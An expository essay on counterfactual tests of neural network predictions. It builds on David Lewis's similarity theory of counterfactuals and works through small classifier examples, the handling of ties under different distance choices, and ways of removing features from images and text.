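# Counterfactual tests of neural network predictions: Lewis's theory, comparison cases and distance

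## Lewis on counterfactuals and causes

A counterfactual test of a neural network's prediction checks whether the network would have predicted something else had some factor been absent. Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application and the applicant wants to know whether the postcode made the difference. A tester can change the postcode, run the network again and compare the two answers. But many possible applications lack the original postcode, and some of them also have a different income or credit history. The network may accept some of these applications and reject others, so the tester has to decide which ones count before drawing a conclusion from the comparison. Philosophers faced the same decision decades earlier, about ordinary sentences of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so". Most of them start from a theory that the American philosopher David Lewis published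 in 1973.

Philosophers call sentences of this form counterfactuals. Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* opens with the example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." The first page, quoted in Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), also summarizes his theory. The sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in every state of affairs in which they have no tails and which otherwise resembles the actual one as much as the lack of tails permits.

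### Truth in the most similar worlds

In ordinary logic, whether "A and C" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether C is true, but the truth of a counterfactual depends on more than the truth of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin. "If Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given her mockery of consumerism. "If Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. Yet the parts of both sentences are false, because Joplin is not alive, drives nothing and metabolizes nothing.

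An older idea, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman examined in 1947, treats a counterfactual as a deduction with unstated premises. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because the lighting follows from the striking, the laws of nature and background facts, such as that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. But the background facts must be ones that would still have held if I had struck the match, and that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the account is circular. Collins writes in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that philosophers distrusted counterfactuals until Lewis and Robert Stalnaker found a way to state their truth conditions without this circularity.

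Lewis started from similarity. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, down to the last detail, and some worlds resemble the actual one more than others do. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, puts two requirements on this ordering. Any two worlds must be comparable, although they may tie. And the actual world must be closest to itself, since nothing else resembles it as much as it resembles itself. Call a world where A is true an A-world. Then:

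> "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the A-worlds most similar to the actual world.

Let $f(w,A)$ be the set of A-worlds closest to a world $w$, and let $[C]$ be the set of worlds where C is true. The counterfactual is true at $w$ when $f(w,A) \subseteq [C]$. If A is true at $w$, then $f(w,A) = \{w\}$, and the counterfactual is true exactly when C is. The definition of causal dependence below relies on this last case.

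The simple version assumes that there are closest A-worlds, which Lewis did not want to assume. "Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility", reprinted in Lewis's *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, uses the example "I am over 7 feet tall". For any world where Lewis is slightly over 7 feet tall, there is another where the excess is half as large. That world seems closer to Lewis's actual height, so there seems to be no closest one. Lewis's official condition is therefore that a counterfactual is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. (It is also trivially true if there are no A-worlds.) The two versions agree where closest A-worlds exist.

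Adding something to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can change whether it is true, which matters a great deal for testing. In the match example, nobody actually strikes the match, and there is oxygen in the room. Let $u$ be a world where somebody strikes the match, oxygen is present and the match lights, and let $v$ be a world where somebody strikes it in a room without oxygen and nothing happens. World $u$ is closer to the actual world, because $v$ differs from it in the oxygen as well as the striking. So "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true. "If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because its "if" clause rules out $u$, and $v$ is the closest world that satisfies it. Collins compares this to looking for a bank, where the closest town may have no bank even though the closest town with a restaurant has one.

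The reversals can continue indefinitely. Lewis gives this sequence: if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued; if I had and you had too, harm would have ensued; if we both had and a third person had done far more than their duty, no harm would have ensued. All three can be true together, so the set of worlds to inspect has to vary with the "if" clause. If the set were fixed and C held at every A-world in it, C would also hold at every world in it where A and B are both true, since those are among the A-worlds.

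Lewis thought that no possible world differs from ours in A and in nothing else. If Caesar never crossed the Rubicon, for example, we must also consider whether he still gave the orders to cross and whether the oars still splashed. The best we can ask for is a world with no more differences than the "if" clause makes necessary. Changing one field of a loan application and leaving the rest alone produces a valid list of numbers, but that list may not describe a possible applicant.

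Stalnaker (1968) published a closely related theory in *A Theory of Conditionals*, five years before Lewis. He began with how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. The person adds the "if" clause to their beliefs, adjusts the others just enough to restore consistency, and checks whether the consequent now holds. Stalnaker then replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. For each "if" clause, a selection function picks one world where the clause is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. The conditional is true if the consequent is true in that world. Like Lewis, Stalnaker required the function to select the actual world whenever the clause is true there, and for the same reason.

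Lewis's and Stalnaker's versions differ in how they handle ties for the closest world. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. Suppose that making them both French would be as large a departure from the actual world as making them both Italian. On Lewis's version, it is false that if they had been compatriots they would both have been French, and false that they would both have been Italian, but true that they would have been one or the other. Stalnaker's version requires a single closest world. Lewis pointed out that if the tie stands, there isn't one, and then every claim about what would have been true if they had been compatriots comes out true, including that they would have been Ukrainian.

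In a compromise based on a method of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, we pick one of the tied worlds arbitrarily and count as true only what is true whichever one we pick. The same counterfactuals are then true as on Lewis's version, but some that Lewis calls false become neither true nor false. Lewis objects that this loses the difference between "might" and "would". It seems right that Bizet and Verdi might have been French and might have been Italian. Lewis can explain this because, on his version, "might" means that C holds in at least one of the closest worlds, and "would" means that it holds in all of them. If a single world, even an arbitrary one, settles every counterfactual, the two words mean the same thing. The same situation arises when the network accepts some of the closest altered loan applications and rejects others. On Lewis's version, the natural description is that the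 network might have accepted, but it is not true that it would have.

Lewis's theory does not settle what makes one world more similar to ours than another. Lewis thought this was a virtue, because counterfactuals are themselves vague and their meaning shifts with the conversation. For example, someone might say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either can be right, depending on whether the speaker has in mind Caesar's ruthlessness or the weapons of his time. Lewis also granted that counterfactuals resting on this kind of similarity have no place in the language of the exact sciences. A tester who replaces similarity with a numerical distance removes the vagueness by choosing what counts as similar, and another tester could choose differently.

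### Causal dependence and causal chains

In the same year, Lewis applied the theory to causation. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had defined a cause in two ways, as an object regularly followed by another and as an object without which the other would never have existed. Later philosophers mostly developed the first definition. Lewis thought its prospects were poor, mainly because a regularity can hold between two things when the first does not cause the second. An effect can be as reliable a sign of its cause as the cause is of the effect, and two effects of a common cause can be reliable signs of each other.

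So Lewis took up Hume's other definition. Beebee (2022) traces the idea in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* to a term paper that Lewis wrote in 1958 for a first undergraduate philosophy course, with the formula "Without C, no E, and with C, E". The idea was a bold departure in philosophy, although courts had long asked whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act.

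The 1973 definition is a more careful version of the student formula. Let c and e be two distinct events. Then e depends causally on c when both of these are true:

- if c had occurred, e would have occurred;
- if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred.

Suppose c and e both occurred. The actual world is then the closest world where c occurs, because it is closer to itself than any other world is. Since e also occurs in it, the half of the definition that says e would have occurred if c had is automatically true. The remaining question is whether e would not have occurred without c. (If neither event occurred, the only question is whether e would have occurred if c had.) So someone explaining a prediction that a network has already made, from an input that has the factor, can concentrate on what happens when the factor is missing.

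The word "distinct" is meant to exclude dependences that are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing a name. If you had not written "rr", you would not have written "Larry", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and does not cause it.

On Lewis's account, causal dependence is enough for causation, but causation can exist without it. Lewis held that causation is transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Causal dependence is not always transitive, because the closest worlds without c may not be the closest worlds without d. In the standard example, an assassin shoots a dictator, and a backup lowers his gun when he sees her pull the trigger. If she had not taken aim, the backup would have fired and the dictator would still have died, so the death does not depend on her taking aim.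 But the bullet's flight depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because the backup has lowered his gun by then. Lewis therefore defined a causal chain as a finite series of events in which each depends causally on the one before, and counted c as a cause of e when such a chain leads from c to e.

Somebody could object to the last link of that chain by arguing that, if the bullet had not been in mid-air, the assassin must not have fired, so the backup would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway. The objector infers the absence of a cause from the absence of its effect, then works out what would have happened without that cause. Lewis called this back-tracking and ruled it out. On his account, if the bullet had been missing, the assassin would still have pulled the trigger and the shot would somehow have failed.

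Lewis defends the ban on back-tracking by comparing how far different possibilities depart from actuality. If a working barometer had shown a higher reading, Lewis thought it better to say that the instrument would have been faulty than that the air pressure would have been higher, because a barometer is small and delicate and the weather is not. The reading therefore depends on the pressure, but not the reverse. If back-tracking were legitimate, every effect would count as a cause of its own cause, and two effects of a common cause would count as causes of each other. The theory of causation is therefore only as good as the similarity ordering it relies on, and philosophers soon objected to that ordering.

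### Nixon's button

Kit Fine's 1975 review of Lewis's book considers the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust". Most people would accept it. But if there is never a nuclear war, a world where Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. The sentence is then false if its truth depends on the worlds most similar to ours.

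Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that Fine had used the wrong kind of similarity. The similarity ordering that governs counterfactuals need not match people's offhand judgments of how alike two worlds are. To find the right ordering, Lewis assumed deterministic laws of nature and a launch system that works perfectly, and compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

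The *war world* matches the actual world perfectly until just before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, a "small miracle" that violates the actual laws. He presses the button and the missiles fly, with no further violation of law. The *lawful world* has no miracle, but under determinism, two worlds that obey the same laws and differ at any time differ at every time, so this world differs from ours throughout the past. The *fizzle world* is like the war world until the button is pressed, and then a second small miracle makes the signal vanish in the wire. Life goes on much as before, but there is a fingerprint on the button and a click on the tape recording, and Nixon is slightly shaken. In the *cover-up world*, an enormous miracle removes the signal and every other trace of the button press, including the light that has already left through the window, and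 from then on the world matches ours perfectly.

Since the sentence about Nixon is true, the war world has to be the closest of the four. Lewis worked backwards to an ordering that makes it so, with these priorities, the most important first:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
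4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even facts that people care about very much.

The cover-up world is further from ours than the war world because it needs a big miracle, and the lawful world is further because it doesn't match ours perfectly at any time. The fizzle world matches ours perfectly over the same stretch of time as the war world, but it needs an extra small miracle and gains only approximate similarity afterwards. Fine's objection was based entirely on that similarity, which now counts for almost nothing.

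The same priorities explain why back-tracking usually fails. The least disruptive way to remove an event is to keep history as it was until just before the event, put in a small miracle, and let the laws run on from there. Lewis admitted that this recipe gives the right answer in most everyday cases, but he did not write it into the definition, because it doesn't cover counterfactuals about kangaroos' tails, which concern no particular moment, and it would rule out backward causation by definition. Nor did Lewis claim that back-tracking is always a mistake. In one example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask a favour after a quarrel. One can truly say, in a special context, that if Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. But Lewis held that the ordinary reading, on which the quarrel still happened and Jack refuses,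 is the one that matters for causation.

This answers Fine's objection, but it relies on counterfactuals whose truth is already clear. Lewis used them to find the similarity ordering, and said openly that this was the right direction to work in. We all know what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, but we have no comparable stock of agreed judgments about what a network's prediction depends on, so a tester can't choose a distance by checking it against them.

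The ranking also gets some verdicts wrong. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems true, but only if the later fall of the coin stays as it was, and the ranking is supposed to give little weight to particular facts of that kind. Now suppose a man always wears his hat in the rain and at other times wears it at random. It is raining and he has it on. It seems wrong to say that he would still have been wearing it in dry weather, so in this case the particular fact should not be held fixed. Lewis knew of such conflicting cases and admitted that he did not know why they come out differently. A plausible explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from more recent theories, is that the hat depended on the rain while the coin did not depend on the bet. Those theories replace overall similarity with a model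 of what depends on what.

Elga raises a more technical objection in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*. He argues from the physics of irreversible processes that in many ordinary cases Lewis's ranking does not make dependence run one way, with the future depending on the present but not the reverse. This threatens Lewis's explanation of why causes come before effects, but it is less of a problem for someone willing to stipulate that the past stays fixed.

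An example with two switches poses a deeper problem, because no adjustment of the similarity ranking seems to solve it. A light is on whenever the switches are both up or both down. Both are now up. If switch A were down, the light would be off, and the same goes for switch B. These two counterfactuals are true only if the position of the other switch counts towards similarity. But then the closest worlds where the switches are not both up are those where exactly one is down, and in all of them the light is off. So on Lewis's theory, if the switches were not both up, the light would be off. Most people hesitate to agree, since both switches might be down. Lucas Champollion, Ivano Ciardelli and Linmin Zhang, who devised the example in 2016, take it to refute every theory based on similarity. At the least, it shows that "if" clauses need care when they can come true in several ways, as "the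 factor is absent" very often can.

### The parts of a network

A neural network's *input* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries in a loan application, which passes through a series of *layers*. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights* set during training, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which is passed to the next layer. The last layer produces an *output score* for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. If there are only two answers, the network can compare a single score with a threshold. For example, a tiny network with two input numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and weights 2 and −1 might accept when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ is above 4. It accepts the input (3, 1),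 which has a score of 5. The inputs that score exactly 4 lie on a line, the *decision boundary*, and changing the input changes the prediction only if it moves the input across that line. A *case* is one complete input, or one complete setting of a layer's activations, and can play the role of a possible world in Lewis's theory. The *actual case* is the one that produced the prediction, and a numerical *distance* between cases takes the place of similarity between worlds.

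## Turning the counterfactual into a test on a network

To apply Lewis's theory to a network, a tester needs something computable in place of possible worlds, similarity and truth at a world. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, supply all three with a *counterfactual model*, which consists of:

- a set of cases, which for them is the set of all inputs the network could receive;
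- a distance between cases, which they take from a norm, a mathematical rule that gives the difference between two inputs a length;
- a rule for what is true in each case. "The applicant owns a home" is true in a case if that input has the feature, and "the network predicts rejection" is true in a case if the network predicts rejection when someone runs it on that input.

Lewis's condition then applies unchanged. "If A had been so, the network would have predicted C" is true if the network predicts C in all the closest cases where A is true. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, arrive at the same condition for classifiers with yes/no inputs. They measure distance by counting the features on which two inputs differ, and report that the resulting conditional satisfies all the conditions of VC, the logic Lewis favoured for counterfactuals.

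A tester can find out what a network would have predicted for a different input by changing the input and running the network. This is easier than working out what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, for which Lewis had to reason about the neurons in Nixon's brain, the wires and the laws of nature. The test also needs no miracle, because the tester sets the input directly. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) compares this kind of change to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which set a variable from outside and ignore whatever would normally determine it.

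But the network provides only the last part of the model, the rule for what is true in each case. Training does not determine which cases count or how far apart they are, so two testers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts about the same network. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) makes the same point about causal models in general: the modeller's assumptions can affect whether one thing depends on another in the model. The cases can also be settings of the network's internal layers rather than inputs, as in *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023).

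### True counterfactuals and minimal changes

Asher, Paul and Russell's Proposition 1 links the truth of a counterfactual to small changes to the input. Let $\pi$ be a prediction other than the one the network makes for the actual case $x$. They call a change to $x$ *appropriate* if it produces $\pi$, and *minimally appropriate* if, in addition, no case closer to $x$ has the same new feature values and also gets $\pi$. Suppose A is true in some case and false in every case closer to $x$. Then, by the proposition, "if A had been so, the prediction would have been $\pi$" is true at $x$ exactly when some minimally appropriate change leads to a case where A is true and the prediction is $\pi$.

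This turns a question about truth into a search for small changes to an input. Researchers already had methods for finding adversarial perturbations, the smallest changes that alter a classifier's prediction. Asher and colleagues point out that, with the right measure of distance, finding one of these is the same as finding a closest possible world where the prediction is different.

The idea is easiest to follow in the special case that they mostly work with. Every feature is a yes/no feature, coded as 1 or 0, and the distance is the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the differences between two inputs feature by feature:

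$$d(x,y)=\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

With yes/no features, this is just the number of features on which the inputs differ. Now let A be a list of feature values, such as "employed and a home owner". There is exactly one closest case where A is true. We get it by giving the listed features the listed values and leaving everything else alone, because any further change would add to the distance. Call this case $x_A$ and the network $f$. Then:

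> "If A had been so, the prediction would have been $\pi$" is true at $x$ exactly when $f(x_A)=\pi$.

So one run of the network is enough to settle the counterfactual.

I would not rely on the general form of the proposition, because it requires only one minimal change that produces $\pi$, while Lewis's condition requires $\pi$ in all the closest cases. The two requirements are not equivalent when the "if" clause contains an "or" and several cases tie for closest, as in an example below. The version for lists of feature values avoids this problem, because no tie can arise there.

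For this special case, Asher and colleagues assume that the features capture everything causally relevant and are independent of one another. They say that both assumptions are false for typical learning systems, but adopt them to make the problem simple and concrete. They add that requiring yes/no features is not much of a restriction, since $n$ yes/no features can represent one feature with $n$ values. But this recoding breaks independence. Suppose three yes/no features record whether a person's favourite activity is climbing, reading or skiing. Exactly one of them should be 1. If a tester switches "reading" from 1 to 0 and changes nothing else, the input describes a person with no favourite activity.

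### The test in five steps

A *factor* is the property whose influence on the prediction we want to test. The prediction *depends counterfactually* on a factor that the actual case has if the network predicts something else in all the closest cases that lack it. To find out whether it does, a tester can go through these steps:

1. **State the factor.** The actual case must have it, and the statement must be precise enough to tell, for any other case, whether that case has it too.
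2. **Fix the cases.** The tester may allow every combination of feature values or only some of them. Liu and Lorini, for example, let the modeller leave out inputs that describe a pregnant man.
3. **Fix the distance.** Only the actual case itself should be at distance zero from the actual case.
4. **Find every closest case that lacks the factor.**
5. **Read the predictions.** If they all differ from the actual prediction, it depends on the factor. If none of them do, the prediction would have been the same without the factor. If some differ and some don't, the prediction might have changed, but it is not true that it would have.

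The requirement in step 3 is easy to violate by accident. Liu and Lorini allow distances that count only some features, and give an example with two features, $p$ and $q$, where only $p$ counts. An input that differs from the actual case only in $q$ is then as close to the actual case as the actual case itself, so a counterfactual with a true "if" clause no longer has to agree with what actually happened.

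Step 2 can also fail by leaving no case that lacks the factor. It is then trivially true both that the prediction would have changed without the factor and that it would have stayed the same. It is sensible to report that the chosen cases do not allow a test.

Steps 1 to 3 are choices, and steps 4 and 5 are computation. It is best to make the choices before looking at any predictions, because someone who has seen the predictions can often find a distance that gives the verdict they want.

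The verdict also applies only to the actual case. Asher and colleagues imagine two loan applicants who both earn €50,000, one a retiree on a fixed income and the other at the start of a promising career. The bank's explanation for one may not hold for the other.

Liu and Lorini note that a classifier, considered only as a function from inputs to outputs, has nothing in between that could depend on the input and influence the output. This removes one of Lewis's complications, the chains of intermediate events like the one that led from the assassin's aim to the dictator's death. A real network does have layers in between, but they are not represented in a test that involves only inputs and predictions.

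### A classifier with three features

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use a classifier that is small enough to check by hand. It has three yes/no features and outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or when $x_3$ is 1. A network with a single unit can compute this: give the features the weights 1, 1 and 2, and output 1 when the total is above 1.5. These are its eight possible inputs, with their distances from two of them:

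| Case $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Output | Distance from (1,1,0) | Distance from (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let the actual case be (1,1,0), which gets the output 1, and let the factor be that $x_1$ is 1. Of the four cases that lack this factor, two get the output 0 and two get 1, so together they don't determine whether the prediction depends on it. The closest is (0,1,0), the only one at distance 1. Its output is 0, so the prediction depends on $x_1$. The prediction also depends on $x_2$, because the closest case where $x_2$ is 0 is (1,0,0), which gets 0. It does not depend on $x_3$ being 0, because the closest case where $x_3$ is 1 is (1,1,1), which still gets 1.

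Now let the actual case be (1,0,0), where the output is 0. Would the output have been different if $x_1$ or $x_2$ had been different? The closest cases that satisfy the "if" clause, both at distance 1, are (0,0,0), where the output is still 0, and (1,1,0), where it is 1. So it is false that the output would have been different, and also false that it would have been the same. We can only say that it might have been different, just as Bizet and Verdi might have been French if they had been compatriots.

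Examples like this cause trouble for the general form of Proposition 1. Changing $x_2$ to 1 is a minimal change, makes the "if" clause true and produces the output 1, but the counterfactual is false because (0,0,0) is just as close.

Asking about one feature at a time removes the tie. If $x_1$ had been different, the output would still have been 0, and if $x_2$ had been different, it would have been 1. An "or" also causes no problem when the tied cases have the same output. If $x_2$ or $x_3$ had been different, the closest cases would be (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), which both get 1, so the output would have changed.

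Step 4 requires *every* closest case because of ties like these. A program that stops at the first closest case it finds could return (0,0,0) or (1,1,0), perhaps depending only on the order in which it tries the features. The tester would then wrongly think the test had given a clear verdict.

A single feature can also produce a tie if it has more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing and on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If she had not liked reading, she might have liked skiing, and the classifier would have picked the mountain. Or she might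 have liked climbing, and it would still have picked the cinema. Both alternatives change one feature, so they tie when we count changed features, and the choice of the cinema does not depend on her liking reading.

A prediction can depend on a factor even if the classifier's predictions differ across the tied cases. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier picks the mountain. On a hot day it would have picked the beach, and on a freezing day the cinema. Neither prediction is the mountain, so the choice depends on the day being mild.

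### Fixing the factor or fixing the outcome

In all these examples, the tester chooses a factor and asks whether the prediction changes without it. Most software for "counterfactual explanations" instead starts with a different prediction and looks for the nearest input that produces it. Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations of this kind so that people affected by automated decisions could understand them, contest them or learn how to get a better result next time. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant because of an annual income of £30,000, but would have made an offer if the income had been £45,000.

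People easily confuse the two questions, because both have answers of the form "if this had been different, the prediction would have been different". But suppose that the lender accepts everyone who earns at least £45,000, that incomes are in whole pounds and that distance is the difference in pounds. The closest cases without an income of exactly £30,000 have incomes of £29,999 and £30,001, and the lender rejects both. So the rejection does not depend on the income being exactly £30,000, even though an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. If the factor is instead "an income below £45,000", the closest case without it has an income of £45,000, and the rejection does depend on it. A search for the nearest accepted application finds this threshold without being given a factor, whereas a tester who starts from a factor has to think of the right one.

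Both questions appear in Wachter and colleagues' account. They introduce their idea with the statement "If q were false, S would not believe p", where q is fixed and the question is what S would believe. When they define the ideal explanation, however, they fix the new score and look for the closest values that would produce it. They stress that a statement like the first describes only what S believes. Similarly, we can find that a network would approve a richer applicant without learning whether that applicant would repay the loan.

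Amgoud and Cooper use the term *necessary reasons* for parts of the actual input without which the decision would have been different, and *sufficient reasons* for new values that would be enough to change the decision. They find that nearly all existing tools produce sufficient reasons.

This difference affects whether an answer exists. If a classifier can give more than one output, some nearest input with a different output exists (at least if the number of inputs is finite), but there may be no necessary reason. For example, on the freezing day with the friend who likes reading, changing the temperature, the activity or both does not guarantee a different outing. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer if it returns only parts of the actual input whose alteration is certain to change the decision.

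The tools start from a different prediction, but they use the search only to find an input. They then state a counterfactual that runs forwards, from the changed input to the changed prediction. They would be reasoning backwards from effect to cause, which Lewis ruled out, if they concluded "if the network had rejected the application, the income would have been lower". The forward counterfactual can be true, but the search selected it for its outcome, so it may give no information about the factor that somebody wanted to test.

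For example, at (1,1,0) the nearest cases with the output 0 are (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). A tool that returns only (1,0,0) shows that the prediction depends on $x_2$ but not that it also depends on $x_1$. Returning all the nearest cases does not always reveal every dependence. If a change in $x_1$ adds twice as much to the distance as a change in $x_2$, then (1,0,0) is the only nearest case with the output 0, although the prediction still depends on $x_1$.

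In Liu and Lorini's main example, Alice is a woman with a job who rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. It would accept her if we changed only her gender or only whether she owns property, but changing where she lives makes no difference. A bank that looks for the nearest accepted application can truthfully tell Alice that owning property would have been enough, and Asher and colleagues warn that such an answer can hide a bias. Somebody who chooses gender as the factor to change finds the bias with one run of the classifier.

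Ties are also common when the search is for the closest input with a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues searched for all such inputs, counting changed features as the distance, for models made of many small decision trees trained on 21 datasets. Their exact search finished for 3,327 predictions, and the number of closest inputs ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. The prediction changes at every input the search collects, so ties do not undermine the claim that it would have changed. But a tool that reports only one input leaves out the others that are equally close, and a complete answer has to join them all with "or". For (1,0,0), the complete answer is that the output would have been 1 if $x_2$ or $x_3$ had been 1.

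Since such lists can be very long, Ignatiev and colleagues also propose a shorter kind of explanation, which specifies the unchanged features that the new prediction depends on. At (1,0,0), changing $x_2$ to 1 produces the output 1 as long as $x_1$ stays at 1, regardless of $x_3$. Changing $x_3$ to 1 produces the output 1 regardless of the other two features. An applicant who wants to act on an explanation needs to know which features must stay the same, because other details of the application may change before the next attempt.

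### When the distance matters

If the factor is the value of one yes/no feature and we hold all the others fixed, only one case lacks the factor, so the choice of distance doesn't affect the result. The same is true if we let the other features vary, provided that each additional change adds to the distance. Suppose the input is (1,1,0), and changing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the distance, all positive. Among the cases where $x_1$ is 0, (0,1,0) is at distance $a$, and the other three are at distances $a+b$, $a+c$ and $a+b+c$. So (0,1,0) is closest for any positive $a$, $b$ and $c$. Liu and Lorini prove, for their distance, that testing a single yes/no feature amounts to flipping it and reading the output, assuming that the flipped input is one of the allowed cases.

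The distance can decide the verdict when there are several ways to lack the factor. Consider again whether the output at (1,0,0) would have been different if $x_1$ or $x_2$ had been different:

| Cost of changing $x_1$ | Cost of changing $x_2$ | Closest case or cases | Output | Would the output have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0,0,0) and (1,1,0) | 0 and 1 | It might have |
| 1 | 2 | (0,0,0) | 0 | No |
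| 2 | 1 | (1,1,0) | 1 | Yes |

The network and the question are the same in every row. A tester who has no good reason to treat one feature as easier to change than the other has no good reason to prefer "yes" to "no" here. It is better to report the tie or test the features separately.

Some features cannot change without changing others, which causes a related problem. Suppose an insurer's network predicts high costs for anyone who is pregnant and ignores gender. We test whether its prediction for a pregnant woman depends on the factor that she is not male. If the tester allows every combination of features, the closest case without the factor is a pregnant man. The network still predicts high costs, so the prediction does not depend on the factor. If the tester excludes pregnant men, the closest case is a man who is not pregnant. The prediction changes, so it now depends on her not being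 male, even though the network ignores gender. The first result is relevant to whether the network uses the gender entry, but it doesn't show how the insurer would treat a real man who is otherwise as similar to her as possible.

In that example, only one other feature had to change. Often several could change, and the distance determines which ones do. Suppose a loan application lists an income of £40,000, a debt of £20,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5. The ratio would be 0.25 if the applicant had half the debt or twice the income. If distance is the total difference in pounds, halving the debt is a much smaller change (£10,000) than doubling the income (£40,000). If distance treats halving and doubling an amount as equally large steps, the two changes tie. If the network also favours high incomes regardless of the ratio, it may accept the applicant with twice the income and reject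 the one with half the debt.

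## Choosing comparison inputs and making a factor absent

When a network reads yes/no features, a tester can make one absent by changing a 1 to a 0, but photographs and sentences have no equivalent setting. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ask how much a network's prediction for a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms depends on the owner. To find out, a tester has to put other pixels where the owner was, and the network then responds to those pixels as well as to the owner's absence. Text raises a similar problem. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use the example of a restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A tester who wants to know whether the praise for the food affected a prediction can delete it or turn it into criticism, and the network may respond differently to each.

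### Arbitrary, realistic and observed inputs

Before removing anything, the tester has to decide which inputs may serve as cases. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The widest choice is to admit every such list. Nearly all of them look like static, but the network returns a prediction for each one. This choice tells the tester about the function that the network computes, which is what matters if an attacker can submit any list of numbers, or if the question is whether the network uses a particular entry at all, as with the insurer's network and the pregnant man. But even if the prediction changes on a list that looks like static, it may stay the same on every photograph that anybody would take.

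A tester can instead admit only realistic inputs, such as photographs somebody could have taken or restaurant reviews somebody could have written. The test can then show what the network would have predicted if the scene or the meal had been different, which is usually what an affected person wants to know. No formula separates realistic inputs from the rest, so testers rely on human judges, on models trained to produce similar inputs, or on closeness to real examples. Errors in any of these methods can make the test's verdict wrong.

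The narrowest choice is to admit only inputs from an existing dataset. These inputs are all possible, but a dataset rarely contains the same dog in the same room without its owner. The closest photograph without a person may show a different dog on a beach. The tester can still apply Lewis's condition, because some photograph in the dataset is the closest. But if the prediction changes, the missing owner, the different breed or the beach could be responsible. The tester can compare many pairs of photographs to estimate the owner's average influence, but can learn little about this particular prediction from a single pair.

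### Removing part of an image

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods work by removing features from an input and comparing the outputs. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarize the results. Let $f$ be the network, $x_S$ the part of the input that the tester keeps, and $X$ an input drawn at random from the data, with $X_S$ the same part of it and $X_R$ the remainder. Applied to the dog and its owner, the main ways of removing the owner are:

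- Set the owner's pixels to a baseline value $r$, such as black or grey, and compute $f(x_S, r)$.
- Blur the owner's pixels.
- Paste in the same region from many other photographs and average the outputs, which gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R)]$.
- Average only over inputs that match this photograph everywhere else, which gives $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. No dataset contains enough of these, so testers have to approximate.
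- Ask a generative model, which has learned to complete images, to paint something plausible into the gap.

(Researchers treat a network's internal activations in much the same way, replacing them with zeros or averages.)

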